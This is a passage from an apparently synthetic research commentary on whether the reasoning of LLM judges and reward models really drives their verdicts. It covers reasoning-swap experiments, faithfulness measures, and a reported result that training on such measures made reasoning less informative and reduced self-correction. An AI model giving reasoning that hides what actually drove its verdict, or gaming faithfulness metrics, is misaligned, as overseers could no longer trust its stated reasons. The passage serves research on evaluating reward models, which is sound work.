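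*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar swap on 398 pairs, using a judge that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. Changing the judging criterion to favour a chosen response moved the judge's preference by 4.58 in log-odds, the t in the earlier formula σ(t). When the researchers restored the original prompt but kept the reasoning from the changed one, the preference still moved by 2.75. The reasoning alone could therefore produce about 60% of the effect. The result might differ for length, because a judge has to interpret a criterion but can respond to length immediately.

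For the swap, the researcher should delete any sentence in the critique that names the winner, because *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that models reading a finished chain of reasoning rely mainly on the answer stated in it. The critique must also be true of both versions, so it can't, for example, praise the original A for being concise.

Developers also shouldn't simply use such a test as a training reward. *CRoS* (2026) examined two common measures of whether reasoning affects an answer. One cuts the reasoning short, and the other inserts mistakes. Scores on the first ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where a single sentence revealing the answer was added. Training on the first measure made the reasoning less informative, and training on the second reduced self-correction.

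Sun and colleagues ran a related test on 1,000 pairs, editing one response to change an important strength or fault. After DeCert training, Llama 3.1 8B updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. This shows that its critiques respond to the evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show how the model reaches its verdicts. Lai and colleagues have released their reward models, so others could run the full swap on them with padded and flattering responses.
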